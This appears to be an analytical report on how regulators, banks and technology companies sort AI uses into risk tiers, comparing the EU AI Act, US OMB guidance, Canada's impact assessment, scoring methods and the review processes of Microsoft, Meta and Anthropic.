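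M-25-21 appears to remain in force after the executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence". But the order keeps the existing statutory definition for now, and agencies need not rewrite existing documents, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* The order also asked for proposed legislation within 60 days, so the legal definition may change later. The high-impact category was still in use that week. A day after the order, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration wanted the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

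### A closed list or an open definition

| | EU AI Act | US M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public and private providers and users | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| What makes a use high-risk or high-impact | An intended purpose on the list, or a role in a regulated product | Being a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety |
| Unlisted uses | Outside the class | Inside it if they meet the definition |
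| Way out | One of four conditions, and no profiling | A finding that the use does not meet the definition |
| Who decides | The provider, before sale | The agency using the AI |
| Outside check | National authorities can investigate and penalise | OMB can request the finding; the public sees a summary |

The closed list is more predictable. A company that sells the same software in 27 countries can classify it once, before any customer has used it, and two companies with similar products should get the same answer. But a harmful use that nobody thought of isn't covered until the Commission adds it to the list. The Commission reviews the list every year and can amend it without a new act of parliament, but it must first meet legal conditions and would normally act only after the use had become widespread.

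Under the American definition, an agency can classify a new use as high-impact on the day it appears. Suppose an agency starts using AI to decide which citizens' letters get a reply from a caseworker. If a letter is the only way to reach some critical service, the use is high-impact even though the list does not mention letters. But another agency could decide that the same tool is not high-impact because the caseworker is the real basis for the decision. Because no outside body has to approve these classifications, both could stand for years.

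Both schemes draw one main line, and the same basic duties apply to every use above it. Canada's federal government instead scores each use with a questionnaire and assigns it to one of several levels. A single line is easier to enforce, but borderline cases matter more because a use just below the line may get no special review. A European provider has to decide which side of the line a doubtful use falls on, whereas the bank in Singapore could put it in a middle tier.

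### One hiring tool under both rules

Suppose a government office receives 2,000 applications for a group of similar jobs and can interview 100 people. Software scores and ranks the applications. A hiring specialist can freely change the list, but 97 of the 100 people she invites are the software's top choices.

The EU would class the specialist's software as high-risk. Annex III covers AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Commission's examples include a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion" to override it, which is high-risk because its scores are a primary input for the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* makes the same point about a recruiter who remains formally responsible. None of the four conditions for an exemption fits, and scoring applicants on their skills and experience is very likely profiling, which would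 cancel the exemption anyway. The software would still be high-risk if the specialist had replaced 40 of its choices instead of three.

In a US agency, the outcome is less certain. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening and hiring, and under the memo a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If the specialist follows the ranking 97 times out of 100, it seems hard to deny that the ranking is a principal basis for the invitations.

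In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, encouraged a narrower view. It told agencies that AI that supports applicant evaluation likely falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM was also exploring new AI tools for the government's hiring platforms. An agency could cite OPM and classify the ranking as mere support. That may be right for a tool that extracts dates from CVs, but it poorly describes one that effectively chooses who gets an interview. M-25-21 leaves the determination to each agency, so OPM's view does not settle the matter.

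The 97% figure alone doesn't show whether the specialist is deferring to the software or has read the applications carefully and reached the same conclusions. The agency could find out by having two specialists each choose 100 people without seeing the scores. If they agree with each other on only 60 names, then agreement with the software on 97 probably doesn't come from independent judgement. M-25-21 doesn't specifically require such a test, but without one an agency has little basis for claiming that its staff make the decision.

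When the rules take effect also matters to applicants. The US practices already apply, so an agency that classifies the tool as high-impact should have tested it and, where appropriate, should offer rejected applicants a human review. The same tool is much more certain to count as high-risk in the EU, but its provider has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027.

### Should a human in the loop lower the tier?

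Singapore's reliance criterion gives a bank some credit for human checks. The Commission says a provider can't avoid the EU's high-risk class "simply by adding" a human reviewer, though human involvement can help to show that a system's task is procedural or preparatory. Under M-25-21, an AI use can be high-impact even with a human reviewer, but the reviewer may affect whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

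The case for giving human review some credit is that it can prevent harm. A doctor who examines every scan before seeing the AI's result will catch some of its mistakes. If her work doesn't affect the tier, her hospital gets the same classification as one that acts on the AI's result automatically. That could put a lot of well-supervised AI in the top tier and leave reviewers less time for other uses.

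The main argument against the credit is that it undermines itself, as residual tiering can. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If adding a reviewer took a hiring tool out of the high-risk class, the provider would no longer have to design the tool for human oversight, and the employer could later cut the reviewer's hours without breaching any high-risk duty. Such cuts are realistic. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

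Reviewers may also defer to the system. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. This is evidence that competent people can get worse at catching errors when a machine is usually right, although a simulated flight task is very different from hiring.

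*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a later set of experiments that is closer to government work. The experiments tested whether people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, relied too heavily on an algorithm's prediction. They found no sign that participants followed it more than the same prediction from a human expert. For tiering, though, it matters far more whether people notice when the advice is wrong, because someone who defers equally to software and experts would still let the software's errors through.

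Human review can fail even when the reviewer doesn't defer to the software. At ten minutes each, reading all 2,000 applications would take the hiring specialist 333 hours, while reading the top 100 would take about 17, so she will probably read only the top 100. She can then reject a weak candidate whom the software ranked too high, but she will never see a strong one it ranked 900th. Her review therefore protects the employer from bad hires much better than it protects applicants from wrongful rejection.

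The Commission therefore seems right not to lower a tool's class just because someone reviews its output. An organisation that sets its own tiers could lower a tool's tier for review that it has tested. The government office, for example, could add 50 strong applications with deliberately lowered scores to the pile and count how many the specialist catches. If she catches 45, her review is a real safeguard, but if she catches only two, the tool should get the tier it would have without her.

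## How are several criteria turned into one tier?

An organisation that sets its own tiers usually rates each use on several criteria, and a use often rates high on some and low on others. US bank regulators give no formula for combining exposure and purpose, and a bank in Singapore has to reconcile impact, complexity and reliance. Four methods can turn the ratings into one tier: a weighted scorecard, a decision tree, a rule that the highest-risk rating sets the tier, and a matrix of likelihood against severity.

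They can give the same use different tiers. Take a bank with three tiers, where a language model drafts credit memos for small-business loans and a loan officer reads and edits each memo before anyone decides on the loan. The bank rates the tool as follows:

- money at stake: medium, because each loan is small;
- harm to applicants: high, because a wrong memo can cost a sound business its loan;
- reliance: low, because an officer checks every memo;
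- complexity: high, because nobody can fully trace how the model arrives at its text.

### Weighted scorecards

A scorecard converts each rating into points, multiplies the points by a weight and adds up the results. Say the bank gives 0 points for low, 50 for medium and 100 for high, and weights money at 40%, harm at 30%, reliance at 20% and complexity at 10%. The memo tool gets 20 points for money, 30 for harm, none for reliance and 10 for complexity. If the middle tier starts at 50 points and the top tier at 80, the tool's total of 60 puts it in the middle tier.

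Those cut-offs come from a sample scorecard in the study by Kiritz and colleagues. They found that most financial firms use some kind of scorecard. Scorecards can handle many criteria with several possible ratings each, and firms find them easier to adjust than trees when the results don't match expert opinion. The sample has four factors, some with several components. Its operational factor is worth 10 points: 5 for whether the model runs on software that its users manage themselves, and 5 for the number of users, rated from 1 to 4. A model that runs on such software and has a user rating of 2 gets all of the first 5 points and half of the second 5, or 7.5.

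The main weakness of adding points is that a low rating can cancel out a high one. The memo tool could do serious harm to applicants, but its low reliance rating keeps it out of the top tier. With a high reliance rating, it would have scored 80.

Firms limit this effect with overrides. One model in the sample scores 59, which would put it in the second tier, but the bank places it in the first because it uses the model in capital stress tests. The head of model risk can also add up to 50 points to any score. At some firms, the person in that role can move a model up a tier but not down.

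Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, raises the more basic objection that labels such as low, medium and high only give an order, so there is no defined way to add or multiply them. The bank assumed that medium lies exactly halfway between low and high. If it had given medium 20 points instead of 50, the memo tool would have scored 48 and dropped to the lowest tier.

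### Canada's public scorecard

Banks rarely show outsiders their scorecards, but Canada's government publishes the scoring rules for its own. Federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, dated 28 May 2026, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version had 51 and 34. The team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

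| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% (rounded) |

The department's score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions.

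A department can earn up to 77 separate points for its mitigation answers. Earning at least 62 of them (80%) lowers its risk score by 15%. A system at 52% then drops to 44.2%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. With 61 points it would get no deduction and stay at Level III, so one answer about safeguards can decide the level.

The deduction takes the most points off the riskiest systems because it is 15% of the raw score. It can lower a system from Level IV to Level III if the raw score is between 76% and about 88%, but from Level II to Level I only if the score is between 26% and about 29%. A department can get lighter requirements by promising good safeguards, which brings in some of the circularity of residual tiering. Fixing the deduction at 15% limits this problem, since a system with a raw score of 90% stays in Level IV however good its safeguards are.

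The weights are also open to question. Data can contribute more points than impact, which covers people's rights, health and economic interests. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Real systems will score something in the other areas, but even the most serious effects on people aren't enough on their own to put a system in the upper half of the scale.

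Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. The average question is worth at most 2.6 points, so ten unknown answers of average weight could lower the result by up to 15 percentage points. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, when they should know more, but assigning unknown answers the highest score would give departments a better reason to find out.

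For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a system that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance claims, with 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation points were too few for the deduction, but the system was in Level I without it, so the department needed neither a peer review nor a notice to clients.

### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the assessor answers questions in a fixed order, and each answer leads to another question or to a tier. The EU's sequence of bans, high-risk uses and exemptions works much like this.

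Kiritz and colleagues discuss a decision tree for banks that Mankotia and Joshi proposed in 2013. A model that doesn't measure risk, price or value goes into the low tier. For any other model, the bank checks whether it uses the model for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. Models with such a use go into the high or moderate tier, depending on exposure, and the rest go into the moderate or low tier on the same basis.

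The memo tool only writes text, so the first question would put it in the low tier. But if the bank asked it to end each memo with a suggested risk grade, the tool would count as measuring risk and would also inform a critical decision. With enough exposure, that added line would move the tool up two tiers, to the high tier.

A tree is easy to explain, and it doesn't produce a score that could look more precise than it is. But yes-or-no questions lose a lot of information and can put too many models in the higher tiers, while questions with more possible answers quickly make the tree hard to read. Only a few of the firms in the study use one. The stress-test override in the sample scorecard is in effect a one-question tree, and combining the methods this way seems sensible when one fact should determine the tier on its own.

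### When the worst criterion decides

US federal agencies use a stricter rule for information security. Under FIPS 199 (Ross and Swanson, 2004, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*), an agency rates the impact of losing a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as low, moderate or high. NIST (2004), the US standards institute, explains that each rating depends on the maximum harm a breach could do. If a system holds several types of information, each rating takes the highest value among them, which *Selecting security control baselines* calls the "high water mark". The system's overall rating is then the highest of the three. A public website with flood warnings has nothing to keep secret, but it is rated high if false warnings could lead to deaths.

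Under this rule, the memo tool goes into the top tier because its harm to applicants is high and no other rating can offset that. But its complexity alone would also have put it there, and complexity would put even the meeting summariser in the top tier. An organisation should therefore apply the rule only to criteria that measure consequences.

The top tier also grows with each added criterion. If 10% of uses rate high on any one criterion, and the ratings are independent, then 27% rate high on at least one of three criteria and 47% on at least one of six. In practice ratings tend to overlap, so the tier would grow more slowly. But the company with 400 uses has time to fully review only 57 of them, or 14%.

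Agencies that want finer distinctions between their systems can soften the high water mark rule by subdividing the levels in a further round of prioritisation (*RA-2 Security Categorization*). CNSS (2014), the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems, does not adopt the single overall high water mark.

### Likelihood against severity

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other, and each cell has a tier. The bank could use two bands on each side, split at a 10% chance of serious failure per year and a loss of $500,000. Uses above both thresholds go into the top tier, uses below both go into the lowest, and the rest go into the middle. If the memo tool has a 9% chance of a failure that would cost $900,000, it goes into the middle tier.

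| Method | What decides the memo tool's tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 60 points out of 100 | Middle |
| Decision tree | It doesn't measure risk, price or value | Lowest |
| Worst criterion | High harm to applicants | Top |
| Matrix | Likelihood below the line, loss above it | Middle |

Now suppose the bank has a second tool, which forecasts how much cash its branches need. It has an 11% chance of a failure that would cost $510,000, so the matrix puts it in the top tier. The bank would therefore review it more than the memo tool, even though its expected loss (the chance times the cost) is about $56,000 a year and the memo tool's is $81,000.

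Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such reversals are a mathematical property of matrices. It also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks end up in the same band. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that scorecards built on ranges have this problem too.

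Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses a US military standard to rate two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the standard would treat the first as negligible in severity and the second as at least marginal. The first leak therefore gets a medium rating and the second a high one, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

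Matrices do worst when severe failures are rare and mild ones common, as one would expect with AI uses that people have tried to make safe. Suppose the bank scores chance and loss from 0 to 1, splits both scales at 0.5, and finds that the two scores always add up to 0.75. A use with a chance of 0.35 and a loss of 0.40 falls in the lowest tier, with an expected loss of 0.14, while one with a chance of 0.05 and a loss of 0.70 falls in the middle tier, with an expected loss of only 0.035. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because they misorder every pair with one use from each of these tiers and ranking the pair at random would be more accurate.

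Moving the lines can't remove the problem. On a chart of chance against loss, uses with equal expected loss lie on a downward curve, while the edges of cells are vertical or horizontal, so some curves must pass through cells of different tiers. Cox therefore asked what a matrix can still guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) lists three conditions:

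- every risk in the top tier is larger than every risk in the lowest;
- a small increase in chance and loss can't move a risk from the lowest tier to the top without passing through the middle;
- as far as possible, equal risks get equal tiers, at least at the two extremes.

Only one three-by-three matrix meets all of them. Its bottom row and left column are in the lowest tier, its top right cell is in the top tier, and the other three cells are in the middle tier. JPT's *Risk management*, an article on the oil industry, reports that most of the papers its reviewers examined assigned colours inconsistently.

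Even the consistent matrix puts every use in the lowest band of likelihood into the lowest tier, however bad its failure would be. If likelihood and loss are each divided into three equal bands from 0 to 1, a use with a 0.33 chance of the worst possible loss is in the lowest tier. A use with a 0.34 chance of a loss of 0.34 is in the middle tier, although its expected loss is about a third as large. An organisation that worries about rare disasters would need an extra rule for them.

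### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices make people discuss risks, which can be more useful than the rating itself, and direct managers' attention to the most serious ones. He also objects that the critics test poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information that people bring to them. His defence is fair when a matrix is an aid to discussion, but weaker when the cell alone determines how many hours of review a use gets.

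Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer, which is the condition for Cox's worst case. The matrix still separated low risks from medium ones correctly, although its low band covered a thousandfold range of risk. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented data points. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Their real data contained no high risks, so they could not check how well the matrix identifies these, and high-risk uses matter most for tiering.

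Labels that rise in proportion to the risk, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, can also help readers understand a risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found this in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, though a matrix was not always clearer than a short text.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's weather bureau, address a different fault. Looking at each level of severity separately can understate the overall risk. Suppose one storm has a 9% chance each of being moderate, severe or extreme, and another has an 11% chance of being moderate and no chance of anything worse. If forecasters warn only when one of these chances reaches 10%, only the second storm gets a warning, although the first has a 27% chance of being at least moderate. Taggart and Wilke instead use the chances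 of *at least* moderate, *at least* severe and extreme harm, and take the highest warning level that any of the three calls for. A bank could rate its AI uses the same way, since they can also fail mildly or badly, provided it can estimate the chances.

### Where the line should lie

Where to draw the line depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a full review costs $10,000 more than a light one, roughly 76 extra hours at $130 an hour, and prevents $200,000 of harm if the use is material. Over-tiering a use costs the company $10,000, while under-tiering one costs $190,000, which is the harm minus the money saved on the review.

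Let *p* be the chance that the use is material. Putting it in the high tier is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that choice is (1 − *p*) × C_over. The expected cost of the low tier is *p* × C_under. The high tier is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

Here the threshold is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%, so the company should fully review a use even if there is a 90% chance that the review will prove unnecessary.

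In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for software that sorts cases into two classes. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. He also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In this example, the company pays for a full review whether or not the use proves material, so the $190,000 must be net of the review's cost. Taggart and Wilke apply the formula to flood warnings. If a missed flood is as bad as a false alarm, forecasters should warn when the chance of a flood reaches 50%, but if it is four times as bad, they should warn at 20%.

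The calculation assumes that a full review always prevents the harm. If a review works only half the time, it prevents $100,000 of harm on average, and the line rises to 10%. Less effective reviews are therefore worth doing in fewer cases, although improving them would usually be the better response.

### What a fixed budget does to the line

The formula also assumes that the company can review every use above the line. Suppose 110 of the company's 400 uses have more than a 5% chance of being material, but the company has time for only 57 full reviews. If harm and review costs are the same for every use, it should review them in order, starting with the use most likely to be material. If the 57th use has a 12% chance, the line in practice rises from 5% to 12%.

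The other 53 uses get a light review, although a full one would be worth its cost. If they have an average chance of 8%, each full review would cost $10,000 and prevent $16,000 of expected harm. The company would spend $530,000 to avoid $848,000 of expected harm, so it should hire more reviewers. Raising the line to 12% is the best use of the hours it has now, but it doesn't make those 53 uses less risky.

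Banks can easily overlook this difference. Kiritz and colleagues recommend tiering models relative to the rest of a firm's inventory and adjusting the scorecard if too many end up in the top tier. This keeps the workload manageable, but if a bank adopts many dangerous uses in one year, the adjustment will move some of them down a tier only because others are worse. A bank could guard against this by recording both lines and reporting to its board how many uses fall between them.

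When the amount of harm varies between uses, it matters as well as the chance that a use is material. A use with a 6% chance of being material and $2 million of preventable harm should come before one with a 30% chance and $200,000, because reviewing the first prevents twice as much harm on average.

### Weights and cut-offs are value judgements

Some parts of the formula, such as the price of a review, are matters of fact, but what counts as harm is a judgment. The company might bear $50,000 of the $200,000 loss and its customers the other $150,000. If managers count only the company's losses, the threshold for a full review rises from 5% to 20%, and many uses that could hurt customers no longer get one.

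Setting scorecard weights involves the same choice, but it is harder to see. One use might score 100 for money and 20 for harm to customers, and another the reverse. With weights of 60% for money and 40% for customers, the first ranks higher, by 68 to 52. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking. The right weights depend on how much customers matter compared with money, and more data about the two uses wouldn't settle that.

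Deriving weights from data does not make them neutral either. Krisper mentions a scheme that Austria's employment office introduced in 2018 to score people's job prospects. Its weights came from historical statistics, so women got lower scores than men. A tiering scheme with weights based on a bank's past losses would similarly give little weight to harm that never cost the bank money.

Taggart and Wilke want forecasters to set the weight of each harm together with the people the warnings affect. In their made-up example of a town that floods, residents judge how bad a closed school or a missed evacuation would be. Companies could ask their customers and staff to make similar judgments, and should at least write down who chose the weights and why.

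### Checking a scheme against past incidents

Calibration means adjusting the weights and cut-offs until the results are right, but firms judge the results in different ways. In the study by Kiritz and colleagues, most firms rely on expert judgement. The developers choose plausible values, look at the resulting tiers and adjust. Firms that already have tiers sometimes use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce them. Both approaches test a scheme against opinion, so if a bank has always put its chatbots in too low a tier, a new scorecard fitted by regression will also place them too low.

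A more independent test would use past incidents. The company could take its 400 uses from earlier years, record which ones turned out to be material, and see where each scheme would have put them. Taggart and Wilke's method can then score the results. With the line at 5%, it adds 0.05 penalty points for each over-tiered use and 0.95 for each missed one, in proportion to the costs of the two errors.

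| | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the top tier | 50 | 100 |
| Material uses caught, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Over-tiered uses | 38 | 84 |
| Missed uses | 8 | 4 |
| Penalty points | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Cost of mistakes | $1.9 million | $1.6 million |

Scheme 2 is better even though it over-tiers more than twice as many uses. But it needs 100 full reviews, so a company that can do only 57 should compare schemes that each put 57 uses in the top tier.

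Incident records are also biased. A full review may prevent the failure that would have shown the use was material, so a correct high tier can look too high. Low-tier uses get little oversight, so their failures may never be recorded. The company can reduce the first bias by counting serious faults that reviewers found before launch, and the second by fully reviewing a few low-tier uses chosen at random.

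Having too few uses to compare is a harder problem to fix. If 20 low-tier uses go a year without a material incident, the true rate could still easily be 10%, twice the 5% line. Even with perfect records, the company would need 59 such uses without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. A large bank may have that many similar uses, but a company with six AI agents will have to rely on judgement.

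## How do technology companies and AI labs tier uses of their own systems?

Microsoft and Meta review products that their own staff build, so they can examine a use before launch. The AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to their models, and customers may use them in ways the labs never hear about. The labs therefore set tiers for customers through usage policies, which anyone using their services must follow.

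### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft gives extra review to AI uses that could seriously harm people. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three possible effects, any of which is enough to trigger a review:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury, which could follow if a safety alert system in a factory failed;
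- a restriction of human rights, for example through cameras that could deter people from assembling in public.

Microsoft considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it can treat a general office assistant as sensitive because of what a user might do with it. The EU's AI Act would classify the same assistant by its declared purpose.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews with the engineers who build the product or the staff who adapt it for a customer. A council of senior executives meets quarterly to oversee the wider programme. Microsoft also has a category above sensitive uses. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes these "restricted uses", on which the Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits. Microsoft doesn't allow any restricted use when it deploys another company's AI application.

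Employees working on other generative AI releases answer a small set of factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI cases through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same period, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Microsoft does not explain how the two groups overlap, but if all 450 were among the 2,500, about 18% of generative AI releases would be in the higher tier, close to the 16% of uses that UK financial firms rated as highly material.

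More than 30% of Microsoft's sensitive cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, and of those about 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. Microsoft gives no share for generative AI as a whole, but *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) named generative AI applications as a notable area of growth in 2024, especially in healthcare and the sciences.

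About 30% of both the generative AI releases and the sensitive cases involved agents, which makes roughly 750 of the 2,500 releases but only about 135 sensitive cases. Either one review can cover many releases, or most agents don't count as sensitive. Yet Microsoft says Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings in a user's Microsoft 365 account, qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities". The three triggers don't mention agents, so reviewers presumably judge what each agent could do.

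For Cowork, the reviewers and Microsoft's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) were concerned about harmful content, unreliable output and attempts to hijack the agent, such as through instructions hidden in a web page. The product team ran custom tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can access only the data its user can access, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. It must also ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception could matter a lot, because someone who types "email the new prices to all our clients" has approved the email before seeing it.

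Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, also went through a Sensitive Use review. One concern was that users leave out important facts. A person with calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, even though it could point to something more serious. The team designed the system to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate it, along with members of the public. In May 2026, Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States. In both cases, the company describes the finished safeguards but doesn't say which ones the reviewers demanded and which the product team would have added anyway.

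Microsoft's rules now also cover AI applications that it buys from others. Staff must check whether a deployment is sensitive or restricted, record the application in an internal registry, and document the risk that remains after safeguards. One tool can need different controls for different uses. Microsoft engineers widely use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but for more sensitive code the company adds protections such as limiting which AI models they can use.

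Reviewers can apparently stop a project. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. But the 2026 report doesn't give the number of refusals, how long reviews take, or how many people carry them out.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has handed much of the sorting in its product risk reviews to software. These reviews cover new features and updates on Instagram, WhatsApp and its other platforms, not just uses of AI. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* revealed the change in May 2025, based on internal documents. Meta aimed to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, which summarises NPR's findings.

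Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and the measures the team must take before launch. NPR reports that human review is no longer the default and that the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and was automating only "low-risk decisions", and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, went further in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*: "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said the company had looked for parts of its decisions that people could write down in advance, so that a system could apply them automatically.

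On that account, the software resembles a decision tree. Suppose Meta's staff have decided that any feature that stores a user's location must offer a delete button. The software can apply that rule to a hundred new features without judging risk again, but it relies on the product team's answers to determine whether a feature stores locations. If the team describes the feature as "nearby recommendations" and doesn't mention storage, the software may never apply the rule.

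Former employees raised a similar concern. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director, objected that engineers "are not privacy experts", NPR reported. A former executive, whom EMARKETER quotes from the same story, warned that launching more products faster "with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that a risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. Even if a questionnaire covers these points, a team can't describe the harm to a group of users it has never considered.

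A tiering scheme normally keeps its closest review for a minority of uses, so the 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Which reviews Meta automates matters more. According to the documents, the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods. Most organisations would put many decisions in those areas in a high tier, so automating them would be hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that only low-risk decisions were affected. However, Meta may not have automated these reviews, and it does not appear to have published a breakdown.

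Meta then cut some of the staff who did this work. In October 2025 it was laying off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. That number comes from press reports, and Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, calls it unspecified. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and needed fewer roles.

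*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes AI as part of the core of Meta's programme, where it finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and looks for problems during development. Protti presents it as a way to strengthen experts' decisions, which suggests a smaller role than the one in NPR's documents. Both descriptions could be accurate if software settles routine cases and helps people with the rest. Protti says the system makes reviews faster and more accurate, but Meta does not appear to have published an error rate or the share of launches that a person now examines. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the cuts removed unnecessary work or useful checks.

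### Anthropic's high-risk uses

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It prohibits some uses, including making or suggesting decisions in criminal justice. It also defines 11 high-risk areas in which customers may use Claude models only with extra safeguards.

| High-risk area | Examples of covered uses |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights or what to do in a specific case |
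| Medical | Diagnosing a condition or adjusting a dose |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments to someone or preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving a loan or setting its interest rate |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy or deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications or starting an eviction |
| Employment | Ranking candidates, setting pay or evaluating workers |
| Education and credentials | Rejecting an applicant or grading an exam that determines graduation |
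| Healthcare access | Setting someone's place on a waiting list |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who is eligible and for how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of an asylum claim or a civil case |

In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate it, the authority to change it, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI was involved.

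Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval. They apply when the equipment can move through shared space, apply dangerous force, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must work independently of the model, so that a robot arm can't exceed a safe speed even if Claude tells it to.

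Anthropic's high-risk rules don't cover general information, internal drafts that aren't the final recommendation, or business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. They might not cover the language model that drafts credit memos for small-business loans, because a loan officer edits each memo and many of the borrowers are companies. If the model recommended rejecting a sole trader's application, the credit rules would probably apply.

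Some decisions wholly in a person's favour don't need human review either, where the law allows this. An insurer with 1,000 claims could let Claude approve 800 in full and have staff review only the other 200. If Claude recommends paying $4,000 on a $5,000 claim, a person must review it, because a partial payment isn't wholly favourable. This rule lets reviewers focus on the people a mistake would hurt most. It covers only insurance claims, coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, eligibility for healthcare, and public benefits or services. It doesn't cover loans, perhaps because a borrower who can't afford the repayments may be worse off after an approval.

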